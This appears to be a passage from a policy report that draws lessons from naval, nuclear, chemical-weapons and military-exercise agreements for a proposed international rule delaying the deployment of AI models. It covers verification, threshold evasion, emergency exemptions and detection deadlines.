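The Japanese naval staff had already asked for designs of a giant battleship in October 1934, two months before the notice. According to the naval history website NavWeaps, Japan's navy minister told parliament in secret that the "coming no-treaty period" would leave Japan free to build ships suited to its needs, so it would not need equal numbers. In February 1936 United Press Association's *Secret Building* relayed a rumour reported from London that Japan was planning surprise construction for when the treaty ended, along with the common belief that Japan could not afford it.

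Britain was preparing too, and laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. That November, Japan laid down the *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was the largest battleship ever built. In early 1938 most foreign attachés in Tokyo guessed that the new ships would displace about 45,000 tons. US naval intelligence still listed them at 35,000 tons in October 1942, and photo analysts worked out the true size of the guns only in February 1944. Japan no longer had to report anything once the treaty ended, so other governments had lost a source of information as well as a limit on Japan's ships.

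### Missile launchers, 1972 to 1977

The Interim Agreement of May 1972, from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles for five years. Neither side could start new land-based silos after 1 July 1972, and each accepted a ceiling on launchers in submarines. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The United States accepted the smaller number because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

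Each side counted the other's launchers by satellite, without admitting inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them. This worked because silos are large and take many months to dig. Baker reports that the two states are widely considered to have mostly complied with this and their later nuclear limits.

A joint commission dealt with doubts in private. In 1976 the Soviet Union admitted that it was late in dismantling the old launchers that new submarine launchers were replacing. It agreed to finish by June and to send no more of the new submarines on sea trials until then. The Soviet Union complained in turn that shelters the United States had put over some of its silos during construction blocked the view from satellites. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

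The larger problem was that the freeze did not limit warheads or define a "heavy" missile. An American silo counted as one launcher whether it held an old missile with one warhead or a new one with three, so both arsenals could grow while the number of launchers stayed the same. The agreement also forbade replacing light missiles with heavy ones, but the negotiators could not agree on a definition, so the United States issued its own, which the Soviet Union never accepted. The Soviet Union then put the SS-19, a much bigger missile than the one it replaced, into modified silos. American critics called this cheating, though the text did not forbid it. An AI agreement that left each state to define "frontier model" would invite the same dispute.

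The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977 with no successor ready. In late September, the two governments had issued parallel statements that each would keep to its limits on launchers while talks continued, if the other did too. They signed a second agreement, SALT II, in 1979, but the US Senate never approved it and it never entered into force. Both sides still broadly respected its main numerical limits until the United States deliberately exceeded one of them in November 1986.

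### New START, 2011 to 2026

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to reach its limits. Each could then deploy up to 1,550 long-range nuclear warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and have up to 800 launchers, including those not in use. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension, which the two presidents agreed to in 2021.

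The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes checks far more thorough than those of 1972. The United States and Russia exchanged lists of their weapons and locations, gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier, and notified each other of movements. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of these, inspectors could go to a base where weapons were deployed, choose a missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them.

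These counts worked by sampling, as re-running a few AI requests would. Suppose a state put extra warheads on 5% of its missiles, and inspectors used all ten annual visits to check one randomly chosen missile each time. They would have a 40% chance of finding an overloaded missile within a year and a 79% chance within three. In 90 days they could make only two or three visits, and their chance would be 10% to 14%. New START could rely on so few visits because a secret excess of warheads would still be there the following year, whereas a breach of a deployment delay ends when the delay does.

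New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States did the same in response. Russia said it would still respect the limits, but the United States had to judge this with its own satellites and other intelligence. Without inspectors, it could no longer rule out a small breach. Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the State Department's January 2025 assessment that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during 2024, though the department had high confidence that there had been no large-scale activity above the limits.

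In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the New START limits for another year, without verification. Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Negotiators had reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi, which US officials did not confirm (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. His pledge resembles the Soviet half of the 1977 exchange, but this time Washington made no matching promise.

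Both militaries could exceed the limits quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could load bombers with nuclear weapons within days or weeks, and has up to 800 weapons available for them. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to submarines would take many months, and reloading 50 more missile silos would take several years. Bombers are the quickest route partly because the treaty counted each one as a single warhead, though a bomber can carry 16 to 20. This was a compromise, made because both sides kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found none on the aircraft to count.

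Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. As of December 2026, no treaty limits the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States, China or Russia.

### North Korea's frozen reactor, 1994 to 2002

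Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze a working reactor at Yongbyon, the plant there that could extract plutonium from used fuel, a fuel factory and two larger reactors under construction. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003. The freeze had no expiry date. North Korea was to dismantle the frozen facilities as the new reactors were completed.

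The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sealed equipment, installed cameras and kept inspectors at Yongbyon. American technicians packed about 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, into sealed cans. For eight years, these measures gave outsiders good reason to believe that the site was producing no plutonium.

But the inspectors could not search the rest of the country. North Korea did not have to accept full checks on its past nuclear work until much of the first new reactor was complete, and builders did not pour its foundations until August 2002. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that an underground site at Kumchang-ri held another reactor. US inspectors got in nine months after the suspicion became public, following long negotiations and promises of food aid, and found empty tunnels. North Korea would have had ample time to remove equipment by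 then, though a reactor of the suspected size would have been hard to take out without leaving signs.

North Korea had also been secretly buying centrifuge technology abroad, including from Pakistan. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, which can be used in bombs instead of plutonium. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002. In mid-November, eight years into the freeze, the United States and its partners decided to stop the oil deliveries. North Korea ended the freeze in December, breaking the seals and blocking the cameras. The last inspectors left on 31 December, less than seven weeks after the oil decision.

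The American response is still controversial. Supporters said the United States could not go on paying for a freeze while North Korea built another route to the bomb. Critics replied that the sealed plutonium was a much more immediate danger than the centrifuges, and that cutting off the oil ended the freeze on it. North Korea extracted the plutonium and, in October 2006, tested its first bomb. How far enrichment had got by 2002 is uncertain, and in 2007 a US intelligence official expressed only moderate confidence that North Korea had a production-scale programme. North Korea did eventually have a serious enrichment programme, and in 2010 it showed visiting Americans a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

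Baker finds the same weakness in the IAEA's older inspection system as a whole. It focused on the sites that states declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

### Iran's six months, and the longer deal that followed

In November 2013 Iran and six powers, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed an interim deal to freeze Iran's nuclear programme while they negotiated. It took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5%, installed no more centrifuges and diluted or converted its stock of 20% uranium, from which it could have made a bomb much faster. It could keep enriching uranium to 5% or less in thousands of existing centrifuges.

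IAEA inspectors could visit the two enrichment plants every day and saw the workshops where Iran made centrifuge parts. The agency reported each month. Iran got access to $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments, some of them after the agency had confirmed progress with the 20% stock. When inspectors reported in November 2014 that Iran had begun feeding uranium gas into a new type of centrifuge at a research plant, the United States objected, and Iran stopped within weeks.

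The negotiators missed their deadline and extended the deal in July 2014, in November 2014 and for several short periods the next summer. The interim limits, originally set for six months, stayed in place for two years, until the longer agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, took effect in January 2016. Their purpose was to stop either side from gaining by dragging out the talks, and both sides still wanted the talks to succeed.

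The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement set different expiry dates for its restrictions. Iran could run about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years. For fifteen years, it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to at most 3.67%. Inspectors would monitor its centrifuge workshops for twenty years and its uranium ore for twenty-five. These inspections were meant to outlast the limits so that other states would still have some warning if Iran expanded its program.

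American opponents objected most to these dates, because Iran could comply fully and still end up with a large, legal enrichment industry. Supporters answered that ten or fifteen years of limits were better than none, and that later governments could negotiate an extension. Trump agreed with the opponents and withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping its main limits and had reported only two slight excesses, both of heavy water. Inspectors later found traces of uranium, mostly from work done before 2004, at places Iran had never declared.

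Iran kept to the main limits for more than a year after the United States left the agreement. It then exceeded them one at a time, announcing most of the steps. In 2021 it cut back inspectors' access and, in April, began enriching uranium to 60%. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions that September, and in October Iran declared that the agreement's restrictions had ended. Inspectors had promptly detected the breaches at declared sites, but neither side had a reason to keep the agreement once the United States had brought back its own sanctions.

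| Agreement | What it froze, and for how long | Who could look | What a party broke or hid | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | New battleships, ten years, later extended to fifteen | Nobody by right; attachés and self-reporting | Overweight cruisers | Japan gave two years' notice; new battleships from 1937 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Missile launchers, five years | Satellites | Late dismantling; a dispute over "heavy" missiles | Lapsed in 1977; parallel statements continued it |
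| New START | Deployed warheads and launchers, ten years plus five | 18 inspections a year until 2020, data exchange until 2023, then national means | Russia stopped checks and may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit | Expired in February 2026; Russia offered to keep the limits |
| North Korean freeze | Plutonium plants, until new reactors were ready | Inspectors, seals and cameras at declared sites | Enrichment elsewhere | Collapsed in seven weeks in late 2002 |
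| Iranian interim deal | Higher enrichment and new centrifuges, six months, extended to two years | Inspectors, daily at the main plants | A brief test of a new centrifuge | The 2015 agreement replaced it |
| Iranian agreement of 2015 | Enrichment, with limits lasting ten to fifteen years | Inspectors, cameras and electronic seals | Little until 2019, then open breaches | The United States left in 2018; Iran declared it over in 2025 |

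### Cheating, leaving and getting ready

Only the North Korean freeze broke down over secret work at an undeclared site. Better inspections at Yongbyon would not have helped, because the inspectors' findings about that site were already correct. Network taps on declared data centres likewise cannot detect work at undeclared ones.

The battleship halt ended when a party lawfully withdrew, and New START expired. Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal is harder to classify because the deal was a political commitment rather than a treaty. American officials said the United States was free to leave, while Iran called the withdrawal a violation and described its own later steps as a permitted response. A verifier could not have saved any of these agreements by finding more evidence, because evidence of compliance does not oblige a government to stay.

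Most agreements allow parties to prepare for the day after expiry, and these preparations are often visible. Britain had designs, shipyards and money ready for 1 January 1937. In July 2025 the US Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had disabled to comply with New START. Work was to begin after 1 March 2026, just over three weeks after the treaty expired. After expiry the US Air Force said it was ready to put more warheads on its land-based missiles and restore nuclear weapons to all its B-52 bombers if ordered, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Such preparations can be a sensible precaution, but the other side has to plan for the worst, which makes renewal harder.

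Finke expects the same with AI. A fixed time limit is the easiest ending to verify because anyone can check the date, but developers who doubt that the states will renew an agreement can spend its last months preparing to speed up.

Each 90-day wait is supposed to end with the owner using the model, so having it ready for day 91 does not threaten the agreement. The agreement itself could also have an end date, which could cut short any waits that began in its last 90 days. For example, if the agreement ends on 31 December, a developer that registers a model on 1 November could start using it on 1 January, after only 61 days, instead of waiting until 30 January. The parties could prevent this by requiring every wait already under way to run its full length.

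A final date also weakens deterrence before it arrives. The earlier calculation was that a state keeps the rule only if *p* × *L* is greater than *g*, where *p* is the chance of discovery, *L* the loss if the rival stops waiting too and *g* the gain from cheating. If the rival's restraint is worth *v* for each later model, and *n* later models remain before the agreement ends, then *L* = *n* × *v* and the condition becomes

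*p* × *n* × *v* > *g*

If the chance of discovery is 25% and *v* equals *g*, the rule is worth keeping only while more than four later models remain. Once four or fewer remain, a purely self-interested state would cheat, and a rival that expected this would be tempted to cheat sooner. An agreement that continued until a party gave notice, as the Washington treaty would have done after 1936, would postpone this problem until then.

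### Whether inspectors or interests kept the limits

The most heavily inspected agreements did not last longest, which suggests that inspections were not what kept limits in place. The battleship halt lasted fifteen years without inspections, and SALT I needed only satellites. The North Korean freeze collapsed after the oil deliveries stopped, even though inspectors were at Yongbyon. The Iranian agreement of 2015 had the strictest monitoring in the table, but the United States left after it had been in effect for little more than two years.

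This comparison is unfair to inspectors, though. Governments insist on the strictest checks where they trust each other least, so agreements with many inspectors start with worse prospects. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of inspection from the effect of distrust. Baker looks at a wider set of nuclear agreements and finds that the strongest verification system of each type has had no known major failure to detect violations. But an agreement can still end even if every violation is detected.

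Political interest explains how these limits ended better than verification does. Japan left a treaty that held its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the American or British total. Iran and the United States kept extending their interim nuclear deal while both wanted a bigger one. The Soviet Union and the United States kept to their launcher limits after these expired in 1977 because neither wanted to pay for an unlimited race. In 2025 Russia offered to keep to the New START limits after that treaty expired, although it had refused all inspections for years.

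The state that is behind has the weakest interest in a freeze, because the freeze keeps it behind. China has long refused to limit its nuclear arsenal while the American and Russian ones are so much larger. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that a halt in Chinese nuclear building would require the United States to cut 2,000 weapons. If countries delayed their AI models for equal periods, China would at least remain free to catch up, which the naval ratio did not allow Japan to do.

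Verification does explain which rules states broke. Italy and Japan exceeded tonnage limits, which other states could not measure, but did not lay down extra battleships, which other states would have seen. North Korea left its plutonium under seal and bought centrifuges instead. When American inspectors stopped counting Russian warheads, doubts arose about only a small number of them.

Political interest in keeping a limit would therefore do less to sustain a deployment delay than it did to sustain the older limits. A government that wanted the battleship halt to continue could see that its rivals had started no battleships, so it had no need to start its own out of fear. But two governments that sincerely wanted to delay AI models could not see each other's internal deployment, and either might deploy early because it wrongly believed that the other had.

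### The nearest match for each version

Version A, which bans only external release, is most like the SALT I Interim Agreement. A rival can check the limit from outside, but the limit leaves out much of what the rival fears. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to a fixed number of launchers, and a company and its government could similarly keep expanding their use of unreleased models under Version A. The Interim Agreement was still worth having because it made one part of the competition predictable and both sides knew what it left out.

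The Iranian interim deal is the best match for Version B, which allows testing but no real work. Iran kept running thousands of centrifuges, and inspectors had to verify that it used them only for permitted enrichment. A verifier would similarly have to distinguish testing a model from using it for a day's programming on the same chips. The deal also ran for months rather than decades, and daily access suited that timescale. However, inspectors can measure how far a uranium sample has been enriched, while no instrument can determine whether a model is running a test or doing work.

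Version C would put the weights under seal, as the IAEA did with the equipment at Yongbyon. Seals and cameras can quickly reveal a violation at the sealed site, but they cannot prevent one. Seals would constrain a developer less than they constrained North Korea, because a developer can copy its model's weights before inspectors seal them. North Korea could not duplicate the plutonium in the sealed cans, so it needed years and foreign suppliers to develop a second route to the bomb.

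## Notice periods and destruction deadlines

Some older agreements have rules like the 90-day wait, under which a state may launch a missile or hold an army exercise only after a set time has passed since it notified the others. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead set a deadline for states to finish destroying their stocks.

### A day's notice of a missile launch

A missile test can look like the start of a nuclear attack for its first few minutes. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice includes the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. It stays valid for four days, so a short postponement doesn't require a new one. The agreement has no end date.

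In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) find no reported disruption to launch notices between the United States and Russia since 1988. In 2023, after the United States stopped telling Russia where its missiles were, a Russian deputy foreign minister promised that Russia would keep sending launch notices (China Daily, 2023). Russia also warned the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024, though the Kremlin said it did so only 30 minutes ahead. Both governments keep most compliance data confidential, so the evidence that they have complied is mainly that neither has accused the other of failing to.

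The agreement has lasted because the sender benefits from it too. A state testing a missile wants its rival to know that it is only a test. Early-warning satellites also detect the heat of a launch almost at once, so the other side would know if the sender had failed to give notice. And the notice reveals little about the missile. In 2000 the two countries agreed to go further by setting up a centre in Moscow where their officers would share early-warning data, and by announcing launches of smaller missiles and space rockets. They never carried out either plan, because of disputes over missile defence, money and legal liability.

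India and Pakistan promise each other 72 hours' notice before a five-day launch window. Alberque and colleagues report that each country complains of missing notices, and that the agreement allows several launches in one window, which could let a state hide an attack among its tests. China has a launch agreement with Russia but has resisted one with the United States, citing concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering. It did tell the United States in advance about a long-range test over the Pacific in 2024.

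Internal deployment of an AI model lacks both features that make launch notices credible. Outsiders cannot see it begin, and a state that starts early wants to hide this from its rival.

### Forty-two days' notice of an exercise

The Vienna Document is a political commitment among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Its current version dates from 2011. A state must give 42 days' notice of an exercise that puts at least 9,000 troops, or certain numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles or guns, under a single operational command. At 13,000 troops it must also invite observers from the other members. The rules cover Europe, including Russia as far as the Urals, and Central Asia.

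Observers can check whether an exercise is as large as its host announced. But they have a right to attend only if the host announces at least 13,000 troops, so a state can avoid the check by announcing slightly fewer.

There is also an exemption for snap exercises, which commanders order without warning their troops. The state has to announce these only when they begin, and has to invite observers only if they last more than 72 hours. The exemption is sensible, because an army cannot test its readiness for a surprise if everyone has known the date for six weeks. Russia used it heavily. According to NATO (2017), Russia's chief of staff counted 24 large snap exercises by November 2017, and some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops.

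NATO also compared the size that Russia announced for its main annual exercises with outside estimates:

| Exercise | Covered by the Vienna Document, according to NATO | Troops announced | Troops estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zapad 2013 | Yes | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | No | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | No | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Yes | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Yes | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

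From 2008 to 2017, Russia announced fewer than 13,000 troops for all six of its annual exercises in the western and southern districts, where the rules applied. NATO concludes that Russia divided large exercises into parts small enough to escape the rules.

NATO is a party to this dispute, and some of its estimates are weak. It lists 40,000 troops for the 2008 Kavkaz exercise, the same number it gives for the force that invaded Georgia days later. *Zapad-2017*, from the London defence institute RUSI, cites official Russian sources that later put Kavkaz at 15,000. Even that lower figure is nearly twice the 8,000 that Russia had announced, and it was enough to require observers.

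The argument was loudest over Zapad 2017, which Russia held with Belarus. Russia said observers were not mandatory because the exercise involved 12,700 troops, below the threshold of 13,000, as TASS's *West-2017 military drills purely defensive* (2017) explained. Ben Hodges, the US Army's commander in Europe, replied that the two countries "broke it up into all these little exercises" that were all connected. Without observers, outsiders had to guess the total. Hodges guessed more than 40,000, according to Infotel (2017). Before the exercise, some Western leaders had predicted 100,000 or more (US Helsinki Commission, 2018). Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) judged that the real number was almost certainly lower than the early reports. Russia then used the exaggeration to dismiss the whole complaint.

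*Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, 2012) describes a resolution that proposed lowering the threshold. A lower threshold would have forced Russia to divide its exercises into more parts, but it would not have settled whether those parts belonged to a single exercise. In 2012 the member states adopted a partial remedy, which requires a state that holds no exercise above the threshold in a given year to announce at least one major exercise. An AI agreement could similarly require each state to register at least its largest new model every year, even if no model reached the threshold.

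### Questions before an invasion

Paragraph 16 of the Vienna Document lets a state ask another to explain unusual troop movements. Ukraine used it 13 days before Russia's full-scale invasion. The U.S. State Department (2023) gives the sequence for 2022:

- **10–21 January.** Latvia announced an inspection near Bryansk, close to the borders of Belarus and Ukraine. Russia accepted the next day, then cancelled on 21 January, citing COVID-19.
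- **11–14 February.** Ukraine asked for an explanation. Russia replied that it was conducting no significant activity that it had to report.
- **15–18 February.** Russia refused to attend two meetings that Ukraine had requested.
- **24 February.** Russia invaded.

Russia apparently held that it had to explain only activities above the thresholds, but paragraph 16 contains no such condition. Its troops very probably exceeded the thresholds anyway. The State Department counted 22 battalion groups near Belgorod, each with a nominal strength of 750, or 16,500 troops in all. They would have stayed below the 9,000-troop threshold only if they averaged fewer than 410 soldiers each. Belarus did not announce the Russian build-up on its territory either, and failed to cooperate when the Baltic states asked about it, according to the U.S. State Department (2025).

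Satellites had already photographed the build-up for months, and the mechanism added a record of refusals. A state that asked about secret use of an AI model might get the same refusals and have no photographs to compare them with.

A missing report is also weak evidence by itself. Russia last sent its annual military data in December 2021, but Uzbekistan has sent none since 2003. The U.S. State Department responded to Uzbekistan's lapse by raising it with Uzbek officials in Washington. An AI register would probably have similar gaps, some due to disorganised ministries. The parties would need a routine way to chase late entries so that they could tell a real refusal from a late entry.

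### Ten years to destroy chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997 and gave its original members ten years to destroy their chemical weapons. They had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven. A state struggling to meet the ten-year deadline could get up to five more years, so the latest possible deadline was 29 April 2012.

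Eight states eventually declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States nearly 28,000. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compared each store with its declaration and sealed or tagged what they found. They also stayed at the destruction plants during operations, watched the weapons arrive and checked that the plants had destroyed them. The member states always knew roughly how much of the declared stock was left.

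The United States and Russia, the two large owners, both missed the final deadline of 2012. Russia started late and relied partly on foreign money. In the United States, people living near the depots objected to incinerators, and the law largely prevented the army from moving the weapons to plants elsewhere. American officials admitted in 2006 that they did not expect to finish on time. By the deadline, the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia about 62%.

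The convention did not allow a second extension. In December 2011 its members voted 101 to 1 to let the late states continue, with completion dates they set themselves and additional reporting and visits. Iran voted against and accused the United States of a breach. Russia finished in September 2017, more than five years after the final date, and the United States in July 2023, more than eleven years after it. When Russia finished, Putin criticised the Americans for being late. But the weapons were under inspection throughout, so other states had little reason to fear that the delay was a trick.

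### Late in the open, or hidden

Undeclared weapons were discovered in less orderly ways. Albania found about 16 tonnes of chemical agent in old bunkers that its government had forgotten, and declared them in 2003. Libya declared a stock in 2004 but hid some mustard agent shells, which were discovered only after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011.

Syria joined the convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and let other countries remove them for destruction within a year. Inspectors then found traces of nerve agents that the declaration did not account for, and Syria amended it repeatedly. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote.

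Russia's case combines both kinds of failure. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia had destroyed its last declared weapons, someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Inspectors had worked accurately at Russia's declared stores for years, but their findings could not show whether Russia had kept anything undeclared.

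The members gave the late states new deadlines and took away Syria's vote. Unlike the late states, Syria had hidden weapons and had also killed people with them. Still, the treatment of the late states shows that an agreement can survive a missed deadline if inspectors can see what remains.

An AI agreement could encourage the same openness about registration. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March but registers it on 20 March, the 90-day wait ends on 18 June instead of 30 May. As long as nobody has used the model, registering late harms only the developer, and the rival has no reason to punish the delay.

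Using a model early is more serious than destroying weapons late. An overdue shell is of little use to its owner while it sits under seal, but a state could use a model to find a software flaw on its first day and then confess. The penalty for an admitted breach should therefore be large enough to cancel the gain, but smaller than the penalty for a breach that others discover. For example, if staff used a waiting model for real work on day 40 and reported it, the 90-day wait could start again. The owner would lose 40 days, which may be enough of a penalty for an accident but would be too little for a deliberate search for flaws in a rival's networks.

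### Splitting a model

A developer could imitate the divided exercises by dividing a model. Suppose an agreement covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer trains a shared base model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, then makes five specialised versions, for programming, biology and so on, using another 3 × 10²⁴ for each. Every version has used 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the threshold. A small program sends each request to the right specialist, so users seem to be dealing with one model. The whole family has used

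6 × 10²⁴ + 5 × (3 × 10²⁴) = 2.1 × 10²⁵

operations, more than twice the threshold.

The Vienna Document's test of a single operational command is easy to evade on paper. An AI agreement would do better to add up the computing of all versions that share a parent or work together in one service, counting the shared base once. This goes further than adding up successive updates to one model, because the five versions exist side by side.

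Dividing a model usually sacrifices more ability than dividing a military exercise does. Two exercises held in the same week can still train the generals to command the whole force, but five specialist models may be worse than one large model at problems that span their subjects. If the developer trained them entirely separately, it would also have to repeat the same basic training five times. Splitting is therefore most attractive when a narrow skill, such as hacking, is enough.

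The evidence also differs. Satellites can count tanks, and soldiers cannot be on two training grounds at once, but nobody outside a laboratory can see whether five model files derive from the same parent model. Training records inside a declared laboratory could show that they do, whereas Russia and NATO could argue indefinitely about whether two groups of soldiers were taking part in the same exercise.

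Governments would probably want an emergency exemption, similar to the one for snap exercises, so that they could use a model before its delay ended to stop a serious cyberattack. Russia's 24 snap exercises show how routine the use of such an exemption can become. The parties could limit each state to one emergency use a year, lasting a few days, and require it to give notice at the start and keep records that its rival can check afterwards. A state could still learn a great deal from a powerful model in those few days, and it would keep that knowledge after the emergency use ended.

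## Whether a breach could be found and answered in time

A state that learns on day 100 that its rival broke a 90-day wait can still punish the rival, but the rival has already had its early use of the model. To do more than punish, the injured state has to notice the breach, establish what happened and respond, all before the cheater gains something that nobody can take back. If detection takes *D* days, attribution *A* days and the response *R* days, and the cheater needs *T* days to secure its gain, the condition is

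*D* + *A* + *R* < *T*

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) applies a similar condition to a pause in which two rivals stop improving their models. Here *T* is the time a secret programme would need to catch up with the leader's frozen model. A scheduled end limits the danger because the leader restarts on that date whether or not it has detected a breach. In the paper's illustrative scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader, or 4.4 months if the two have equal computing power. Both are longer than a single 90-day wait, so one secret breach matters most between states whose models are nearly equal.

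The time available also shrinks, because both sides keep adding chips during the pause. Twelve months into the pause, Gan's follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after 24 months it needs 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start and too slow a year later. The parties to a deployment delay would also have to review their deadlines, because each new generation of chips lets a hidden site run more copies.

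### Iklé's question

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator that expects to gain more than it loses. In January 1961, when the debate over a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to catch a secret test, he asked in *Foreign Affairs*, "after detection—what?" He argued that a government might accept detection if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

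*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts that Iklé thought most of the possible responses to a violation were weak. International condemnation would soon fade. Sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect a policy it cared about more. The injured country could also restore the military position that existed before the agreement. But if that is the worst a violator faces, it has little to lose by cheating, because it gains if undetected and only returns to its earlier position if caught. Iklé therefore put more faith in punitive measures that could leave the violator worse off in the long run. These would also burden the injured country, which would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

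### How soon nuclear inspectors have to notice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of nuclear material into finished metal bomb parts, and uses this conversion time to decide how soon inspectors must detect that material has been taken. The agency assumes that the state has already built its workshops, practised with substitute materials and finished the rest of the bomb. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares these estimates with the agency's detection goals at the time.

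| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either one inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

Cochran thinks the first estimate is realistic, because Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But the goal for metal allows at least three times as long as the work takes. Even a month would be too short for diplomacy, since the agency's staff have to write a report and its board has to take the matter to the UN Security Council. The agency also inspected less often than its goals required, because it lacked resources and member states resisted.

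A registered AI model most resembles the metal, because it needs no further conversion. Under Version B of the example rule, the weights are already loaded on working chips for testing on day 1. The time a cheater then needs depends on its goal. A team looking for one serious flaw in a rival's software might need only hours or days, which no inspection schedule could match. A laboratory that wants faster research gains a little every day, so a response on day 40 would still deny it more than half the benefit.

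An agreement could set a deadline of a few days for noticing large-scale use of a model and a longer one for noticing use of a single copy, because 64 copies do as much work in 32 hours as one copy does in 86 days. The IAEA makes a similar distinction between abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a bomb's worth of material at once, and protracted diversion, in which it takes small amounts over a long time.

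Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, doubt that the method used for nuclear weapons would work for AI. Inspectors can use a country's uranium and centrifuges to estimate how close it is to a bomb, but nobody can reliably predict when AI will gain a new ability. This objection is weaker for a rule about finished models, because evaluators can measure the registered model's abilities during the wait. If the model found a serious flaw in the test software within an hour on day 10 of the wait, the two states could increase their checks on day 11.

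Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse conclude that AI rules need prevention as well as deterrence, since a penalty may come too late. They propose chips that use a secure processor to block forbidden calculations and stop working if someone tampers with them. Such a chip could block a registered model from running before day 91. But the processor would have to detect altered copies, and the states would need it in nearly every capable chip, including the millions already installed.

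### A breach that starts on day 5

Suppose a state registers a model on 1 March, which is day 1, and a military unit starts using a copy on day 5. The rival hears about it during the wait:

- **Day 5 (5 March).** The unit puts one copy to work on undeclared servers.
- **Day 40 (9 April).** An engineer tells the rival's intelligence service.
- **Day 42 (11 April).** The rival demands a challenge inspection.
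- **Day 47 (16 April).** Inspectors get in, after a five-day delay like the one the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. They find an empty room with new power cables.
- **Day 52 (21 April).** An intercepted message supports the engineer's story.
- **Day 65 (4 May).** After arguing over the evidence with its agencies and allies, the rival's government responds.
- **Day 91 (30 May).** The wait ends, and the unit may use the model legally.

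Detection took 35 days, attribution 12 and the response 13. By then the unit had used 60 of its 86 possible days of early access. If its copy of the model ran 30 agents around the clock, they had done 43,200 hours of work. The response could affect only the remaining 26 days.

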